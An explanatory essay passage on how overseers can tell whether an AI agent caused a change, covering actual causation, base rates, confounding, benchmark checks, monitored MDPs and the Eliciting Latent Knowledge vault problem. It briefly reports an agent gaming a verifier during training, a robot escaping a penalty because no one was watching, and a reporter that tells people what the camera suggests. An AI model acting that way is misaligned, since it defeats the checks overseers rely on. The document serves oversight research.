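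- *Precedence*: the agent acted, and then the change happened.
- *Difference from a no-op*: the change would not have happened if the agent had done nothing.
- *Actual causation*: the agent's action was a cause of this particular change, given what else happened that day.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check, but it proves very little about what caused a change. If an agent reads a file at 10:00 and a colleague deletes it at 10:01, the agent acted first but had no part in the deletion.

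Comparing what happened with what would have happened under a no-op, where the agent does nothing, can show that the agent didn't cause a change. But the comparison gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same change. Suppose the agent deletes a file at 10:00, and a clean-up program would have deleted it at 10:01. The file would be gone at 10:05 either way, so a comparison at that time wrongly suggests that the agent didn't cause the deletion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people would still say that Suzy broke it.

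Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 to handle such cases. In Halpern's modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, holding them at the values they *actually* had and changing X to some other value would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

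In the file example, the file was already gone when the clean-up program ran, so the program removed nothing. If we hold fixed that the program removed nothing, and suppose that the agent had not deleted the file, the file survives. The agent's deletion is therefore an actual cause of the file being missing. The clean-up program's run is not an actual cause, because the file would be missing without it whatever else we hold fixed.

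Two sufficient causes can act at the same time. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Earlier versions of the definition call each one a cause. In the modified version, only the two together are a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern doesn't think anyone can prove that one of these definitions is right, and judges them by how useful they are.

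An agent can also fail to prevent a natural change. Suppose rain blows through an open window and ruins some papers while a robot stands idle nearby. Comparing the robot's behaviour with a no-op shows no difference, because the robot did nothing. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, its behaviour can be compared with any other action, including closing the window, so its inaction is a cause. But so is the inaction of everyone else who could have closed the window.

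*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) addresses such problems by adding a theory of what normally happens. In a later version, an alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If closing windows is the robot's job, its failure to close them is a cause, but a visitor's failure to do so is not. Someone still has to decide what is normal, just as someone had to choose a baseline for side effects.

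| Case | Did the agent act first? | Would a no-op have made a difference? | Was the agent an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads a file, and a colleague then deletes it | Yes | No | No |
| It asks a colleague to delete a file, and the colleague does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It deletes a file that a program would have deleted a minute later | Yes | No | Yes |
| It and another program crash a server together, when either would have been enough | Yes | No | Part of a cause |
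| It does nothing while rain ruins some papers | No | No | Yes, if closing the window was its job |

Halpern proves that if changing one variable would have been enough to prevent an outcome, every version of the definition counts that variable as a cause. The definitions therefore include every cause that the no-op comparison finds, but they sometimes add causes they shouldn't. Suppose an agent backs up a file, and a colleague deletes the original only because a backup now exists. If we hold the deletion fixed, the data survive because of the backup, so the backup is an actual cause of their survival. But if the agent had done nothing, the data would have survived anyway, because the colleague would not have deleted the original. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because of the antidote.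 He again relies on normality to avoid giving the bodyguard credit.

Identifying the cause also depends on which variables the model includes. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke can't show which of them broke it. The model needs a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, an overseer needs to know whose deletion removed a file, which the state of the folder doesn't show.

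### Base rates

Suppose other people and programs change a file in 20% of hours, and the agent wrongly changes it in 0.2%. In 1,000 hours, others change it in about 200 and the agent in about two. An alarm that sounded at every change would catch all of the agent's wrong changes, but about 200 of every 202 alarms, or 99%, would be for changes made by other people or programs.

Further evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

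odds after = odds before × Pr(evidence | agent) / Pr(evidence | someone else)

If there is a 1% chance that the agent made a given alteration, and the agent's alterations are ten times as likely as people's to look a certain way, then finding that this one looks that way raises the probability to only about 9%. To reach 50%, the overseer needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely if the agent made the alteration as if a person did.

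A log that records the author of each write can provide such evidence. Suppose it always attributes the agent's writes correctly but sometimes attributes other people's writes to the agent:

| What the overseer has | Probability that the agent made the alteration |
|---|---|
| The file has changed | 1% |
| A log entry for the agent, where 1% of others' writes carry its name by mistake | 50% |
| The same, with a 0.1% error rate | 91% |
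| The same, with no errors | 100% |

Some test environments already keep such logs. Zheng and colleagues compared guards using a database that logs who made each write and what the record contained before and after. The simulated phone in Froger and colleagues' Gaia2 logs every event and whether it came from the agent, the user or the environment.

A log of authors doesn't show whether a write was wrong. If an agent makes 20 proper changes and 2 improper ones, only 2 of its 22 entries are a problem, so the overseer also needs to know what the agent was allowed to change. If the agent asks a colleague to make a change, the log names the colleague as the author. There is no such log for changes in the weather, a share price or a user's opinions.

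### An agent that acts because it foresees a change

Without a log, an overseer may look for a correlation between what the agent does and what happens next. Suppose a robot with a barometer closes the shutters when it expects a storm. Air pressure is low on 10% of days. A storm follows on 80% of those days and on 2% of the others. The robot closes the shutters on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others.

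| | Chance of a storm if the shutters are closed | Chance of a storm if they are open |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 41% | 3% |
| Low-pressure days | 80% | 80% |
| Other days | 2% | 2% |

An overseer who doesn't know about the barometer sees that storms are about 14 times as likely after the robot closes the shutters. Pressure is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both the robot's action and the outcome. When the overseer compares only days with the same pressure, the apparent effect disappears.

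When changes tend to follow an agent's actions, an overseer can be misled into thinking the agent caused them, provided that explanation is plausible. A program that restarts servers when it expects them to fail will seem to cause failures. An agent that acts just before things improve by themselves will get undeserved credit. The risk of this mistake is greatest when the agent can see warning signs that the overseer can't.

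*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts hidden confounding with an ordinary POMDP, in which the agent knows that part of the state is hidden and plans accordingly. A hidden confounder biases standard estimates, and the bias can't be detected from the estimates themselves. The survey's medical example is the severity of an illness, which affects both the treatment a doctor chooses and how the patient fares.

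Averaging over many trials removes random noise, as Trimponias and Dietterich note, but it doesn't remove the effect of a confounder. A million days of data would give the overseer of the shutters a very precise estimate of the difference, but that difference would still be misleading.

### Ways to find the agent's effect

One remedy is to make the agent do nothing at random times. If a coin toss decides on which days the robot leaves the shutters open, the weather can't influence the decision, and any lasting difference between those days and the others is due to the robot. The drawback is that the shutters sometimes stay open in a storm. The counterfactual oracle that earns rewards only for hidden answers uses the same method, and its drawback is that nobody can use those answers.

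Random inaction also needs a lot of data when the agent's effect is small. The agent's wrong alterations raise the share of hours in which the file changes from 20% to only about 20.16%. The overseer would need about 500,000 hours with the agent and as many without it, or 57 years of each, for this difference to equal two standard errors. An accurate log would record one of the agent's wrong alterations about every 500 hours.

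Developers can also replay events in a simulator with the agent's action removed. Froger and colleagues' simulated environment always develops the same way from a given starting state and random seed, and developers can return to an earlier event, edit the agent's step and run the scenario again. This shows the action's effect in a single case instead of its average effect. Outside a simulation, someone first has to build a model of everything else, including how people would have reacted. Even a model with the right probabilities may be wrong about a single case, as with the two rules that gave the mail robot's letters the same chance of arriving.

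The overseer can also compare what the agent touched with similar things it did not touch. Suppose the share of hours with an alteration rises from 18% to 24% in the agent's folder after the agent starts work, and from 17% to 22% in comparable folders. Subtracting the 5-point rise in the comparable folders from the 6-point rise in the agent's folder gives an estimated effect of 1 percentage point. This method takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the agent, but it assumes that all the folders would have changed by the same amount without the agent. It also fails if the agent's work affects the comparison folders, for example because people move their files there.

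The choice of comparison also matters in tests of agents. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) examines whether agents answer questions correctly because they come across the answer during the test. It compares runs with no added source, runs with a source containing the correct answer, and runs with an otherwise matching source containing a wrong answer. The last group is included because any extra document might change what an agent does. Across three models, success was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so the answer itself made a difference.

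Luo and Peng caution that these are average effects and don't identify the cause of success in a single run. The same is true of any comparison between groups. Suppose that an agent is switched off on randomly chosen days, and that a file changes on 20% of those days and on 30% of the days when the agent is running. If the agent never prevents a change, then a third of the changes on the days it runs would not have happened without it, but the comparison can't show which ones.

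### Checking actions and checking results

Developers of agent tests face the overseer's question when they decide whether an agent completed a task. Many compare the final state with the desired one. *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, compares the final contents of its database with the desired contents and sometimes also checks the agent's replies for certain text. In some of its tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should not change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

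A check on the final state also credits an agent with work that others did. This happened in Zheng and colleagues' tests, although their log would show which program made the successful write.

Gaia2's verifier checks the agent's actions against a human-written list, including their content and whether each came after the steps it depends on. It does not restrict reading. Messages to the user count as actions, so an agent that should have refused a request can't pass by staying silent. The verifier also distinguishes an agent that was right the first time from one that put an event in the wrong place and then corrected it.

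Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. A language model that judged the whole run at once agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it accepted were successes.

The 98% figure comes from runs by agents that were not training against the verifier. When Froger and colleagues used an early version as a training reward, an agent learned to get bad answers accepted, so they had to add another check. The verifier also rejects reasonable alternatives to the listed actions, such as sending the right message through a different messaging app.

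Checking an agent's actions can miss failures that checking the final state would reveal. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a fault in MedAgentBench, a test that uses medical records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the software reports success, but no record changes. The grader scores the agent's message without checking the record.

| What happened | Check on the final state | Check on the agent's actions |
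|---|---|---|
| Another program did the agent's work | Passes | Fails |
| The agent made a wrong change and then reversed it | Passes | Fails |
| The agent made the right change and another program undid it | Fails | Passes |
| The agent requested the right change, but it never took effect | Fails | Passes |

An overseer therefore needs both checks to know both what the agent did and how things turned out. Even then, the first row may call for judgment, because an agent that saw the work was already done was right to leave it alone.

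### Monitors that change by themselves

Both kinds of check assume that the monitor is working. But the monitor's own state can change without anyone noticing, such as when a camera runs out of power or a supervisor goes home.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add such a monitor to an MDP. The environment produces a reward r at every step, but the agent receives only what the monitor passes on, which may be nothing (written ⊥). The monitor's state m changes according to

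Pr(m′ | m, s, a_m, a)

where s is the state of the environment, a is the agent's ordinary action and a_m is an action directed at the monitor, such as asking for feedback. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a device's battery level and an expert's location as examples of what m can include.

In Parisi and colleagues' example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. The floor dries by itself before the owner returns, which removes the evidence, so the robot never receives a penalty. The spill was still as undesirable as if the owner had been watching, and the robot should not treat the missing penalty as approval. Separating the monitor from the environment makes this explicit, because the monitor affects what the robot is told about the reward but not the reward itself. In another example, an agent that counts missing rewards as zero calculates that it has found a route worth 2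 in total, when the best route is really worth 0.

Some rewards may never be observable. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider all the worlds that would look identical to the agent and differ only in those rewards. Their agent first tries to observe every reward it can. If an action's reward is still unknown after enough attempts, the agent plans as if it has the worst possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to an outcome the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold, even though the third path may lead to a more valuable treasure.

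*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies agents that use what they learned in monitored states to estimate rewards in unmonitored ones. Such an agent relies less on worst-case assumptions, but its estimates will be wrong if the unmonitored states differ in some important way.

In all this work, the agent can see the monitor's state, but an overseer often can't. Suppose a camera has a 0.01 probability of failing each hour, and nobody would notice if it did. After 100 hours, the probability that it still works is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a working camera would raise an alarm only once in 500 hours, silence is almost no evidence that the camera works. Staging a test event once a day, and repairing the camera if it misses one, would keep the probability that it works at about 0.79 or higher.

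### Whether a report describes the sensors or the world

Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing. A real sensor can work normally and still give a false picture. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, explores this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault to protect a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, and they can't learn this from the prediction if the camera could show a diamond that has gone.

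The AI's internal model may contain the answer, since it may need to represent what happens in the vault to predict the camera's images. The owners could therefore train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions using that model. They would show it many situations in which they knew where the diamond was and reward correct answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- one that reports what the AI's model represents about the diamond
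- one that reports what a person looking at the camera's images would conclude

The training examples can't separate the two, just as they can't separate a healthy plant from one its owner would call healthy. The two differ only when the images are misleading, which is when the owners most need the answer.

Adding more sensors helps in practice, because a false picture then has to be consistent with all of them. But the second kind of reporter can also learn to predict what a person would conclude from the larger set of sensors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several other training methods and describe a possible case in which each would fail. They require a method to work in the worst case they can think of, so a method that fails their test might still work for many real systems.

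The fault in MedAgentBench is an easy version of the same problem, because anyone could open the record and see that it had not changed, despite the message that it had. The owners of the vault have no such record to check, so if the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, they have no reason to ask who took it.
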